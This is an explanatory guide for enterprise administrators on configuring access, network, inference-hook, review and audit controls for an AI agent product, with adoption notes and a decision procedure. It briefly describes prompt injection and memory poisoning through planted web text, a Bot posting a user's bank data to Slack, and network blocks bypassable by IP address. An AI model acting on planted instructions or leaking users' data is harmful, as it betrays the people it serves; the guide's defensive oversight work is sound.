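While Cursor's account team answers those questions, an Enterprise administrator can already restrict which sites and apps Bots reach, screen what they send to a model, and record what they do. On 3 September, SpaceXAI announced access, network and audit controls for companies in xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) and described the product as "secure by default". That is fair for accounts, because a new Bot can't use any until someone signs it in, but less true of the administrator's settings, most of which start open or switched off.

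The table lists the controls in the order an administrator would set them. It combines Cursor's page of 31 October with xAI's pages of 12 and 23 November.

| Control | What it governs | Default | Plan | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enable switch | Who can use Grok Bot | Off | Enterprise | Personal subscriptions, and data already on hosted computers |
| Network policy | Sites the hosted computer can reach | All sites allowed | Enterprise | Model requests (inferred) and coding agents |
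| Connector policy | Apps that Bots can connect to | The team's existing Cursor policy | Both, but the MCP allowlist is Enterprise only | The same services' websites |
| Apply to MCP servers | Whether connected apps must match the network allowlist | Off | Enterprise | Differences between apps that share a web address |
| Inference hooks | The content of each model request | Not set up. New ones start in Shadow mode | Enterprise, in beta | What Bots do, and what providers keep |
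| Enforce Auto-review | Whether members can turn off checks on risky actions | Off | Enterprise | Memory writes and most settings changes |
| Execution on Local Computer | What Bots may do on a member's own machine | Each member chooses, starting from "ask every time" | Both | Files that members attach themselves |
| Audit logs | A record of administrative and security events | Not stated | Enterprise | Most of what Bots do |
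| Action Recording | A record of Bots' actions | Off | Enterprise | The content of messages and files |

### Turning Grok Bot on

Enterprise administrators turn Grok Bot on in Cursor's dashboard and can limit it to chosen groups. It makes sense to start with a small pilot group, because most of the tests below are easier to run before the whole company depends on the app. During setup, the administrator accepts the Grok Bot Terms, which make the company responsible for what Bots do. The setup window also offers to turn on Cursor's coding agents if they are off. A team that doesn't need Bots to delegate programming can decline.

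If an administrator later turns Grok Bot off, every member is blocked, but their hosted computers remain intact. On 31 October, Cursor listed a separate control that permanently deletes many members' computers and stored files at once. An administrator closing a pilot should use this control, then end the members' sessions in the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff sign-ins.

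The switch needs two tests. First, someone outside the pilot group should try to use the app. Second, a pilot member should schedule a harmless routine, such as writing the time to a file every hour. The administrator should then turn Grok Bot off and check whether the routine still runs.

### Setting the network policy

The network policy has four modes. The default allows every destination. "Allow All Sites Except These" blocks up to 50 named sites and their subdomains. The other two modes allow only the destinations on the company's list, plus Cursor's default destinations in one mode and the few that the hosted computer needs to run in the other.

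Blocking named sites is the weaker approach. xAI calls it "best effort, not a security boundary", because a Bot can still reach a blocked site through its IP address. While any site is blocked, the tool that fetches web pages for Bots also stops running the pages' scripts, so some pages come back empty. Blocking one file-sharing site may therefore stop Bots from reading an unrelated supplier's catalogue.

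An allowlist is safer if the company knows which sites its Bots need, but it doesn't cover the coding agents that Bots launch, which have their own network settings. A Bot that can't reach a site might hand the job to an agent that can, so the administrator should restrict both or turn delegation off. A group can have its own network policy, which replaces the team's policy even if the group's is looser. Locking the team's policy makes it apply to everyone.

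One way to test the policy is to ask a Bot to open a blocked site in the browser and then fetch it with a typed command. If the block works, the browser shows a connection error that doesn't mention a block, and the command returns error 403. Running computers pick up a policy change within about a minute, and sleeping computers pick it up when they wake. At the start of September, Cursor applied policy changes only when a computer was created or restarted, so older instructions may tell administrators to restart every computer.

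### Why blocking a provider's website does not block its model

Blocking Anthropic's domain in the network policy should not keep data from Claude, because model requests leave from Cursor's servers, not from the hosted computer. This is an inference from the published architecture, since neither xAI nor Cursor says outright that the policy does not cover model requests. The diagram xAI published on 23 November supports the inference. It shows the network policy between the hosted computer and the web, and model providers on a separate path from Cursor's servers. xAI also gives the same reason for a similar gap in connected apps.

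When a company blocks named sites, Cursor already applies the block to traffic from its own servers for connected apps. It could presumably do the same for model requests. But xAI lists what this blocking mode covers (typed commands, the browser, the page-fetching tool and connected apps), and model requests are not on the list.

A company can partly test this by giving its pilot group the strictest allowlist, with no model provider on it. If the Bots still answer, they can reach at least one model that isn't on the list, so leaving a provider off is not enough to exclude it. This wouldn't prove that Claude is still in use, because the usage page no longer names models.

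### Why connected apps need a separate switch

Grok Bot inherits the connector policy that a team already uses in Cursor. If an administrator approved a connector last year so that programmers could query a database, it is now available to every member's Bots, including those of members in sales. Administrators should review the list of approved connectors before enabling Grok Bot, and test the policy by asking a Bot to use a blocked app, which should appear as "Disabled by team admin".

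Even a strict network allowlist doesn't cover most connected apps unless an Enterprise administrator turns on "Apply to MCP servers", because Cursor's servers make the calls to those apps. This setting is off by default and appears only in the two allowlist modes. The network policy already covers connectors that run on the hosted computer itself.

With the switch on, Cursor checks the web addresses an app contacts and refuses the connection if any are missing from the list. A US firm that uses Zoho CRM, for example, has to allow the intermediary's address, ah-api.merge.dev, as well as Zoho's sign-in and data addresses. Removing one of these addresses from the list is a quick way to confirm that the switch works.

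Outlook, OneDrive and Microsoft Teams all use the address graph.microsoft.com, so a firm that allows that address for Outlook also allows it for the other two. To let Bots read email but not stored files, the firm must block OneDrive in the connector policy.

### How inference hooks work

An inference hook lets a company inspect a model request before the model runs. It works in four steps:

1. Grok Bot prepares a request, which may include the user's prompt, web pages and results from apps.
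2. Cursor signs the request and sends it to a security server that the company runs itself or uses through a vendor. The signature lets the server confirm that the request came from Cursor and that nobody altered it.
3. The server answers "allow" or "deny".
4. If the hook is enforcing its decisions, a denial stops the request. In Shadow mode, Cursor records the denial in the audit log and sends the request to the model anyway.

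This is the closest thing to data loss prevention, which is software that stops sensitive information from leaving a company. It can catch material the user never typed, such as a patient's name in an app result. It can also look for prompt injection, text planted in a web page or document to manipulate the Bot. But xAI documents only the two answers, so the server apparently can't remove a phone number and let the rest through.

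In early September, Cursor wrote that data loss prevention hooks were "not available", and xAI repeated this in its copy from 23 September or later. By 31 October, Cursor listed inference hooks as a beta feature for all Enterprise teams. A security review that rejected Grok Bot in September for lacking such a control is therefore out of date, although a beta feature can still change.

xAI does not state in its overview whether the signed request names the model or the provider that will receive it, and refers readers to a separate page for the request format. The administrator can settle the question by inspecting a real request in Shadow mode. If the request names the provider, the company's server could deny everything bound for Anthropic, and could keep the record of providers that the usage page no longer offers. Tasks would fail whenever Grok Bot chose Anthropic, because the server has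 no documented way to redirect them. The company would also need to know whether Cursor asks again when it switches providers after an outage. Without a provider name, the server can judge only the content.

Anthropic offers Claude Enterprise customers a feature of the same name, and its documentation raises more questions to ask Cursor. According to *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, Anthropic sends the customer's server a signed request containing the conversation transcript. According to *Configure Inference hooks*, Claude doesn't process a request until the server answers. If the server fails or takes too long, Anthropic either blocks the request or lets it through uninspected, depending on the customer's setting. A message that a hook blocks on claude.ai stays in the conversation.

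Cursor's version may work differently, so an Enterprise customer should ask:

- What happens to a request when our server does not answer?
- Does denied text stay in the conversation and go out again with the next request?
- Do the hooks cover requests to the Auto Review model and to coding agents?

Hooks on a company's own Claude account probably won't inspect Grok Bot's requests, which presumably reach Anthropic through Cursor's account.

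### An illustrative test with 1,000 requests

Suppose a firm wants to deny any model request that contains a payment card number. A tester gives Bots 50 tasks involving invented customer records. The tasks produce 1,000 model requests, eight of which contain an invented card number. In Shadow mode, the hook flags 30 requests, six of them correctly.

Of the hook's 30 flags, 6 are correct and 24 are false alarms, so its precision is 20%. With so few flags, a second run could give a noticeably different figure.

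Twenty-four false alarms among 992 harmless requests is a rate of 2.4%, but the share of tasks interrupted could be much higher. Each task involves 20 requests on average, and one denial could be enough to stop it. If false alarms fell at random, a task with 20 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one (1 − (968/992)^20). Real false alarms would probably cluster, because an agent usually resends earlier parts of a conversation with each new request, and the same harmless number can trigger the rule every time. The tester should therefore count interrupted tasks as well as flagged requests.

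Precision also doesn't measure what the hook missed. Here it caught six of the eight card numbers, or 75%. The tester knows this only because the card numbers were planted. With real traffic, someone would have to check a sample of the 970 requests that the hook did not flag.

Suppose 20 of the false alarms are 16-digit order numbers. The last digit of a card number is a checksum, which a random 16-digit number matches only one time in ten. If the firm adds that check to its rule, about two of those 20 should remain. The hook would then make about 12 flags, six of them correct, for a precision of 50%. The two card numbers it missed need a different fix. They might be in a scanned receipt, which a rule that searches text can't read.

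If the firm had started with blocking, it would have stopped 24 harmless requests along with the six it wanted to catch. Staff who see their work fail for no obvious reason may switch to a personal account, where the firm's hooks do not apply. Shadow mode lets the firm find and fix the bad rule before it turns on blocking.

Shadow mode offers no protection, though, because all six correctly flagged requests still went to the model. Real card numbers should therefore stay out of Grok Bot during the test, and afterwards too, because Cursor's standard contract bans payment card data. The precision needed before turning on blocking depends on the rule. A firm might accept one false alarm for every correct flag from a rule that stops leaks of clients' bank details, but not from one that looks for the word "confidential".

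### Enforcing Auto Review

Inference hooks check what goes into a model, while Auto Review checks what a Bot is about to do. Auto Review covers typed commands, app calls, browser and screen use, changes to routines, and work handed to other agents. It can let an action proceed, ask the user or refuse. It doesn't check every memory write, so a Bot that reads a false statement on a web page might save it as a fact and act on it weeks later.

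Members can turn Auto Review off unless an Enterprise administrator enables "Enforce Auto-review". Cursor's first documentation did not mention this setting, but Tech Dev Notes records that by 10 September Cursor described it as an Enterprise feature. Administrators should enable it before writing team rules, because the rules do not apply without it. An "Ask first" rule makes a Bot wait for approval before an action such as sending an external email, and overrides any rule that would allow the action automatically.

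Enforcement matters most for Bots that a team shares. Cursor wrote on 31 October that, without enforcement, a shared Bot runs without Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer an approval request. Two days later, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) promoted shared Bots that work in Slack and Microsoft Teams and offer to take on tasks unprompted. More work may now happen in chats with this gap.

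Group settings can undo the lock. Except for network policies, they can only loosen the team's settings, and someone in several groups gets the most permissive of those groups' settings. If the sales group is exempt from enforcement, a finance manager who also belongs to it can turn Auto Review off. Administrators should check every group's Grok Bot tab, not just the main page.

Auto Review is an AI model and can misjudge an action. A company can test it by adding a rule that requires approval for external email and then asking a Bot to write to a test address. The company should repeat the test several times each with the email connector, with webmail in the browser and in a shared Slack channel, because one success doesn't show that the model will always decide the same way.

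### Limiting access to members' own machines

The team setting for local execution is a ceiling on what members can allow, and it defaults to "Always allow". Each member's own setting, which defaults to asking before every command, still applies if it is stricter. Teams and Enterprise administrators can lower the ceiling to "Never allow", which xAI recommends unless Bots have a specific reason to work on members' machines.

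If the ceiling stays the same, a member can choose "Always allow" and stop seeing the prompts. Auto Review may not replace those prompts, because xAI describes it as governing work inside the hosted computer. The administrator can test the setting by asking a Bot to read a harmless text file from a laptop. "Never allow" should block this, but a member can still attach the same file to a chat.

A related Enterprise setting, on by default, lets members send a Bot's web traffic through their own computers. A website that trusts the office's network address may then trust the Bot too. Administrators should turn the setting off unless a Bot needs it.

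### Logging the tests without collecting prompts

An administrator needs evidence that the controls work, but a log full of prompts would be another place confidential data could leak from. Cursor's recent security incident is a reason for care. Cursor explained in *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, that an attacker had obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, one of the firms that run models for it. The incident involved data that Cursor "stored and shared", although the company said that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

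Action Recording is enough for most tests. It records which tools a Bot used and whether Auto Review, a hook or the member allowed each action. It leaves out message text, screenshots and file paths, and removes secrets from typed commands. But it keeps web page titles, which can be sensitive on their own. For example, a page title in an HR system might include an employee's name and the word "grievance".

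On 23 September, Cursor also documented conversation content export, a far more revealing option that sends the text of prompts and answers to a company's own logging system. The export can include what Bots send to and receive from connected apps. Cursor first removes email addresses and recognisable passwords or keys, but xAI warned that this cannot catch every secret or piece of personal data. The option was off by default. xAI's security page of 23 November no longer mentions it, so administrators should look for it in Team Settings and leave it off during tests.

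The server behind an inference hook is easy to overlook. It receives every Grok Bot request, even in Shadow mode, including those from colleagues who are doing real work at the time. If the server or its vendor keeps them, the company has built the archive of prompts it was trying to avoid. A safer procedure is:

1. Give each invented record a random code, such as TEST-4827, and write down the expected result before the test.
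2. Log only the time, the code, the rule that fired, the server's answer and whether it was correct. These are enough to calculate the precision and the share of planted records that the hook caught.
3. Turn off storage of full requests on the server, on any equipment in front of it and in its error reports.
4. Get the vendor's retention period in writing, if a vendor runs the server.
5. Delete the log on a date set in advance.

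Replacing customer data with a hash, a code calculated from the original, is not safe, because anyone with the log could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

Checking flags on real traffic is harder because someone has to read a flagged request to decide whether the flag was right. The company can hold flagged requests in a restricted queue, let one reviewer record a verdict, and delete the text within a day.

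### What a self-serve Teams administrator can do

A self-serve Teams administrator has no off switch, network policy, inference hooks, Auto Review enforcement or detailed logs. As of 31 October, these controls remained:

- Set local execution to "Never allow".
- Block connectors the team does not need.
- Stop Bots from launching coding agents, which they can do by default.
- Turn off public sharing of Bot templates, which starts on for Teams customers.
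- Leave Bots' own email addresses off, as they are by default.
- Write Team Rules, such as a ban on moving company files to personal accounts.

The first five controls are real restrictions. Team Rules are instructions to a model, and a Bot may fail to follow them. The administrator can ask members to leave Auto Review on but can't force them to.

An administrator could block addresses ending in cursorvm.com on the company's network as a crude substitute for the off switch. In its advice on connection problems, xAI explains that the app can't link to the hosted computer if a company's security gateway blocks these addresses. But chat may keep working, a phone on a mobile network would avoid the block, and routines already running in the cloud might continue. The block could also disrupt other Cursor features, so it needs a trial on one machine first.

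Companies may also be able to use outside monitoring. Runlayer, which tracks the use of AI tools at work, describes hooks for Grok Bot's hosted computer in its document *Grok Bot*. The hooks can monitor activity on that computer but can't block it, and Runlayer calls the feature experimental.

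## Deciding whether to allow it, and for which work

Several other AI products also send work to more than one model provider, and most give administrators more control over the choice of provider. A company that wants an AI agent but can't accept an unknown provider should look at those products first.

### How other products treat administrators

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, began using Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in September 2025. In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor and gave administrators a setting to exclude it. Anthropic was on by default for most commercial customers but off in the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries, so firms there sent it no data unless an administrator turned it on.

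GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets companies on its business plans enable or disable individual models. Developers can then pick an enabled model themselves, or let the software pick one and see which it used. Automatic routing can therefore work within an approved list. Both descriptions date from early 2026, and Microsoft and GitHub change these settings often, so a buyer should confirm them in the current admin pages.

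The file-sharing service Box publishes a list of its AI models, last changed on 26 November. Each model's label includes the company that supplies or hosts it, so a customer can see that Box's Claude models run on Amazon's servers. Developers can name the model in each request. Some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, stay off until the customer enables them, and a customer who selects one accepts that additional subprocessors may handle its data.

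Splunk, which makes security monitoring software, gives administrators a simpler choice. They pick either "frontier" models or Splunk-hosted models, depending on their organisation's compliance requirements.

Grafana Assistant, which answers questions about a company's monitoring data, is closer to Grok Bot because customers can't choose the provider. But Grafana Labs' *Privacy and security* names three possible chat providers (Anthropic, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock) and one web search provider (Tavily), so a reviewer has only four companies to check. It also gives a retention promise for each. The assistant can access only the dashboards and data that the user can already open.

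Claude Enterprise uses only Anthropic's models, so customers know which developer's model read a document. Its inference hooks, in beta since August, resemble Grok Bot's. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview*, one setup covers all Claude Enterprise products and checks both prompts and the text of uploaded files. Customers can also exempt certain roles and introduce the checks gradually.

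| Product | Who chooses the provider? | Can an administrator block one? | Can the customer see which model answered? | Regional default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot (November 2026) | Grok Bot's software | No | No, according to the documentation | Hosted computers in the US. US-only model processing requires enrolment |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (early 2026) | Microsoft, though some features let users pick Claude | Yes, Anthropic | In some features | Anthropic off in the EU and UK, on in most other places |
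| GitHub Copilot (early 2026) | The user, or the software in automatic mode | Yes, by disabling its models | Yes | Depends on the organisation's policy |
| Grafana Assistant | Grafana Labs | No | Not documented | Not documented |
| Splunk's AI Assistant | The administrator, between two groups of models | Only by choosing the other group | The group, at least | Not documented |
| Box AI | Box by default, or the developer for each request | Optional models stay off until enabled. Not documented for core models | Yes, when the developer names it | Not documented |
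| Claude Enterprise | Only Anthropic's models | Not applicable | The developer is always Anthropic | Not compared here |

These products do different jobs. For example, neither Grafana Assistant nor Splunk's assistant can fill in a supplier's web form. The closest match to Grok Bot is probably Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Owners can turn off Cowork's built-in browser even on the smaller Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*. Cursor gives self-serve Teams customers no such control and no way to turn Grok Bot off.

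### What is known about adoption

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, and that businesses were the fastest-growing category (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). She did not say how many of those users work for businesses. *连续16天增长创纪录* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes to the web analytics firm Similarweb a figure of more than 600,000 daily users by 26 October, but this is weaker evidence because it is an outside estimate that reached 凤凰网 through two other outlets.

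On 3 September, xAI wrote that "thousands of organizations" had adopted the product and named three: Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers; Supermicro, which makes servers; and ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople. It did not disclose what data they let Bots handle or the terms of their contracts. None of the three is a hospital, a bank or a public body. The post also predates Musk's announcement about outside models, so it is poor evidence that a cautious buyer has examined and accepted the current arrangement.

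The most detailed case studies describe SpaceXSI's own use of Grok Bot. In a September post, SpaceXSI (2026) reported that its combined support team had handled a 175% increase in tickets without hiring, and had resolved some for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Bots that set up customer accounts, send invoices and collect payments. These case studies suggest that the product can do real work, but they are less useful for judging data risk, because SpaceXSI runs Grok Bot and can see and change things that its customers can't.

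Some of the early adoption came from a free trial. For two weeks from 3 September, Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers could invite their whole organisation, including people without a seat. An administrator who took part should find out who joined, because even people who tried the app for an afternoon may still have logins and files, such as customer lists, on hosted computers.

### What went wrong for early users

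Constantin cites a Business Insider report that some early users had deleted personal AI agents over privacy worries. The report covered agents from several companies and didn't indicate how common such deletions were. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, raises similar concerns about Meta's Muse and notes that withdrawing an agent's access to data can be difficult.

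One of the public scares involved Grok Bot directly. In October, the technology founder Shane Mac wrote that his Bot had posted his personal bank balances and a spending breakdown in his company's Slack, under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes screenshots in which the Bot apologises and offers to delete the message. According to *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026), the leak happened after Mac's agents shared one cloud computer.

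One man's story can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show that a company can have a leak without any outside model provider doing anything wrong. Mac's bank balance would have reached Slack even with Anthropic excluded. Keeping his personal accounts away from his work Bots would have prevented that. A decision about Grok Bot therefore has to cover which accounts the Bots can use as well as which companies receive the data.

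### A decision procedure

A company does best to decide separately for each kind of work, because it may reasonably allow Bots to research suppliers but forbid them to handle payroll.

The first step is to list and classify all the data the Bot could reach, not just what the task needs. A Bot that books meetings through a manager's email account can also read the redundancy plan in that inbox, so the work belongs in the same class as the plan. If that seems excessive, the company can give the Bot a separate account that contains only what it needs.

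**2. Contracts.** The firm should check its client contracts and confidentiality agreements for limits on subprocessors, where data may go and the use of AI. A clause requiring consent before the firm shares data with a new supplier can rule out Grok Bot even if the data is not personal. The firm should then check Cursor's contract, which bars some data, such as health records.

**3. Subscription plan.** The decision depends partly on whether staff would use Enterprise, self-serve Teams or personal subscriptions, because only Enterprise lets an administrator keep the app off, limit it to a group and restrict where Bots can go.

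**4. Choose an outcome.** The table gives a starting point for each combination. The most restrictive row that applies should decide.

| Data the Bot could reach | Self-serve Teams | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Public information and low-risk internal material | Allow, with written rules | Allow |
| The company's own confidential data, or ordinary customer data with no contractual limit | Keep it out, or allow a few named tasks | Limited pilot, then wider use if it goes well |
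| Client data under a contract that limits subprocessors | Block | Block until the client consents or Cursor agrees in writing to exclude other providers |
| Data that Cursor's contract bars | Block | Block unless a signed amendment allows it |

Someone should record the decision, the reason for it and the date of each document they relied on. In August, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* listed questions that buyers needed answered before using the app for serious work, including how it stores credentials, what audit trail it leaves and how to recover from a wrong action. By November, the documentation covered credentials and audit trails in detail. Recovery still depends mostly on the customer, because no setting can recall an email or reverse a payment.

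### The case for blocking

Blocking Grok Bot makes sense when a single exposure would break the law or a contract, because no test can make that risk acceptable. It also makes sense for a company that sees little benefit yet. The documentation on model restrictions changed within three months of launch, and a company that waits until spring may get better controls. The only drawback of waiting is the delay.

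The main argument against blocking Grok Bot is that staff may use it anyway. According to 凤凰网, new users have been able to get it through an X subscription since 12 October, from $30 a month. An employee who pastes a client's letter into a personal account bypasses all the employer's controls. A ban therefore needs to cover personal subscriptions explicitly, and it will work better if the company offers another tool for the same jobs.

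### The case for a limited pilot

A pilot gives a company evidence from its own work, which vendor case studies and news stories can't provide. When SpaceXSI began rolling out Grok Bot for its own support, it connected the bot to a few systems, limited it to internal notes and required human approval for every change, so staff could check its work before customers saw it. Cursor similarly advises customers to start with read-only tasks and drafts, and to require approval for sending, buying and deleting.

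A firm can also limit what each connector does. Cursor's *Model and integration management* describes approving individual tools within a connector, so an administrator might allow a tool that reads invoices but not one that pays them. Cursor wrote these instructions for its wider service, so the firm should use the pilot to confirm that the limits also apply to Bots.

The benefit of using a Bot depends heavily on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to prepare a supplier comparison, or 6 minutes to brief a Bot and check its work. Over 100 comparisons, the Bot saves 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. If four go wrong and each takes two hours to fix, the saving falls to about 15 hours. If each takes just under six hours, the Bot saves no time. Using a Bot is probably worthwhile for supplier comparisons but might not be for sending invoices, because one wrong invoice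 can damage a customer's trust as well as take an afternoon to fix.

Even if a pilot of 100 tasks produces no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be around 3%, because at that rate about 1 in 20 such pilots would show none. The company should widen access gradually, starting with work where mistakes would do little harm.

The pilot needs an end date, a named owner and a budget. As of 31 October, Cursor offered spending limits only for the whole account, not for Grok Bot separately. Musk has called the cost of serving the app unsustainable, so the current allowances may be a poor guide to next year's price.

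### The case for wider use

A company that is too cautious can miss out on a useful product. Much office work involves public or low-risk information. Sending a list of conference venues to an unknown model provider, for example, carries negligible risk. Agents are also most useful when they can work across several apps, so a pilot that allows only one may make the product look worse than it is.

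Wider use is reasonable on Enterprise when the pilot has gone well, the contracts allow it and Cursor has answered the important questions in writing. The company should still expand use group by group, because marketing may be ready months before finance and HR may never be ready.

### A 20-person agency on self-serve Teams

A hypothetical design agency has 20 people on Cursor's self-serve Teams plan. It holds clients' mailing lists and photographs of unreleased products. Its contracts require confidentiality but don't name permitted subprocessors.

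The agency can decide what the staff may do with Grok Bot, but not whether to turn it on, because every member already has it.

**The agency should allow Bots for low-risk work only.** Staff may use them to research public websites, draft the agency's own social media posts and compare printers' prices. They may not give Bots mailing lists, information about unreleased products, or access to personal bank or email accounts. The agency should restrict the few settings it controls and explain the rules to everyone, since it can't enforce most of them.

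The agency should also check who needs a seat. If only four people write code, it could cut team access to Grok Bot from 20 people to four by removing the rest from the team. The other 16 could still buy personal subscriptions, so the written rules should cover those.

A client contract that forbids unapproved subprocessors would change this decision. The agency would then need a control it can enforce, so it would have to either move to Enterprise and keep the app off for anyone who handles that client's work, or choose another product.

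### A US software firm whose customers limit subprocessors

A hypothetical firm sells scheduling software to 60 companies. Twelve of its customer contracts list the subprocessors it may use, which include Cursor and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The firm has Cursor Enterprise, and its programmers use only approved models.

**The result is a block on Grok Bot for customer data and a small pilot elsewhere.** The support team can't use it, even for the other 48 customers, because all 60 share one ticket system and a Bot with access to it could read any ticket. Marketing can join the pilot if its Bots have no access to customer accounts.

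Programmers should keep starting coding agents directly in Cursor, where the firm's approved list applies. The firm should also stop pilot Bots from launching coding agents. If it decides to allow this later, it should first check the default model in its Cursor settings.

Suppose all 60 customers agree to let the firm use Cursor's current providers, on condition that they get 30 days' notice of any new one. Cursor promises 30 business days' notice, or about 42 calendar days. The firm would have about 12 days to spot each change and tell its customers, so it would need to check Cursor's list weekly rather than monthly. If a change is urgent, Cursor may give notice only after making it, and the firm would then break its promise however often it checked.

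**What would change it:** a signed commitment from Cursor to send the firm's Grok Bot requests only to providers that its customers have approved.

### A European hospital

A hypothetical hospital in Belgium wants Bots to reschedule appointments and answer routine email. It would buy Enterprise and connect Bots to the appointment system and a shared inbox, but not to medical records.

Even if the hospital left out the medical records, it would still be sharing health data, because an appointment at an oncology clinic reveals something about a patient's health and patients describe symptoms in ordinary emails. Cursor's standard data processing agreement bars health data, so the hospital would break its contract with Cursor on the first day.

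Another obstacle is that the hosted computers are in the United States and Cursor does not support running Grok Bot on a customer's own servers. The hospital therefore can't keep the work inside its own network, which it might be able to do with other software.

**The hospital should block Bots** by leaving the Enterprise switch off and telling staff that the ban includes personal subscriptions. The communications team could use Bots safely for public information, but the benefit is probably too small to justify an exception that other departments might misunderstand.

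The hospital could reconsider if it had a signed amendment that allows health data and binds every company that could receive it. It would still need a legal basis for sending the data to the United States, and would have to check national rules on where it may store patient data. If European hosting also became available, a pilot with invented appointments would be a sensible next step.

### What should reopen a decision

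An approval from September could rest on controls that the November documentation no longer describes. The person responsible should set a review date, perhaps every three months, and look again sooner if any of these happens:

- **Cursor adds or removes a subprocessor.** Check what the new company does and whether client contracts permit it. A departure matters too, because its work may move to another provider.
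- **A documentation page changes.** Save dated copies of the pages behind the decision and compare them at each review. The log that Tech Dev Notes keeps can help to find new pages but doesn't replace reading them.
- **Cursor changes its contract or privacy terms.** Check that any promises in the order form still take priority.
- **The product gains a new ability.** With version 1.0, for example, SpaceXSI promoted Bots that join video calls. A company that had approved a Bot for drafting documents had not necessarily approved that.
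- **Someone reports a security problem.** The security firm Profero said in November that a weakness it had reported in August had stayed open for more than 75 days, according to קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*. Ask Cursor whether it has fixed the problem, and consider pausing sensitive work until it answers.
- **The company signs a new client or starts a new kind of work.** One strict contract can change the answer for a shared inbox that was acceptable the day before.
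- **A Bot makes a serious mistake.** Pause the routine, find out which accounts the Bot could reach, and reclassify the work if the original list missed any.
- **Cursor offers a new control.** If it introduces a way to exclude providers or restores model names to the usage records, a blocked task may become acceptable.
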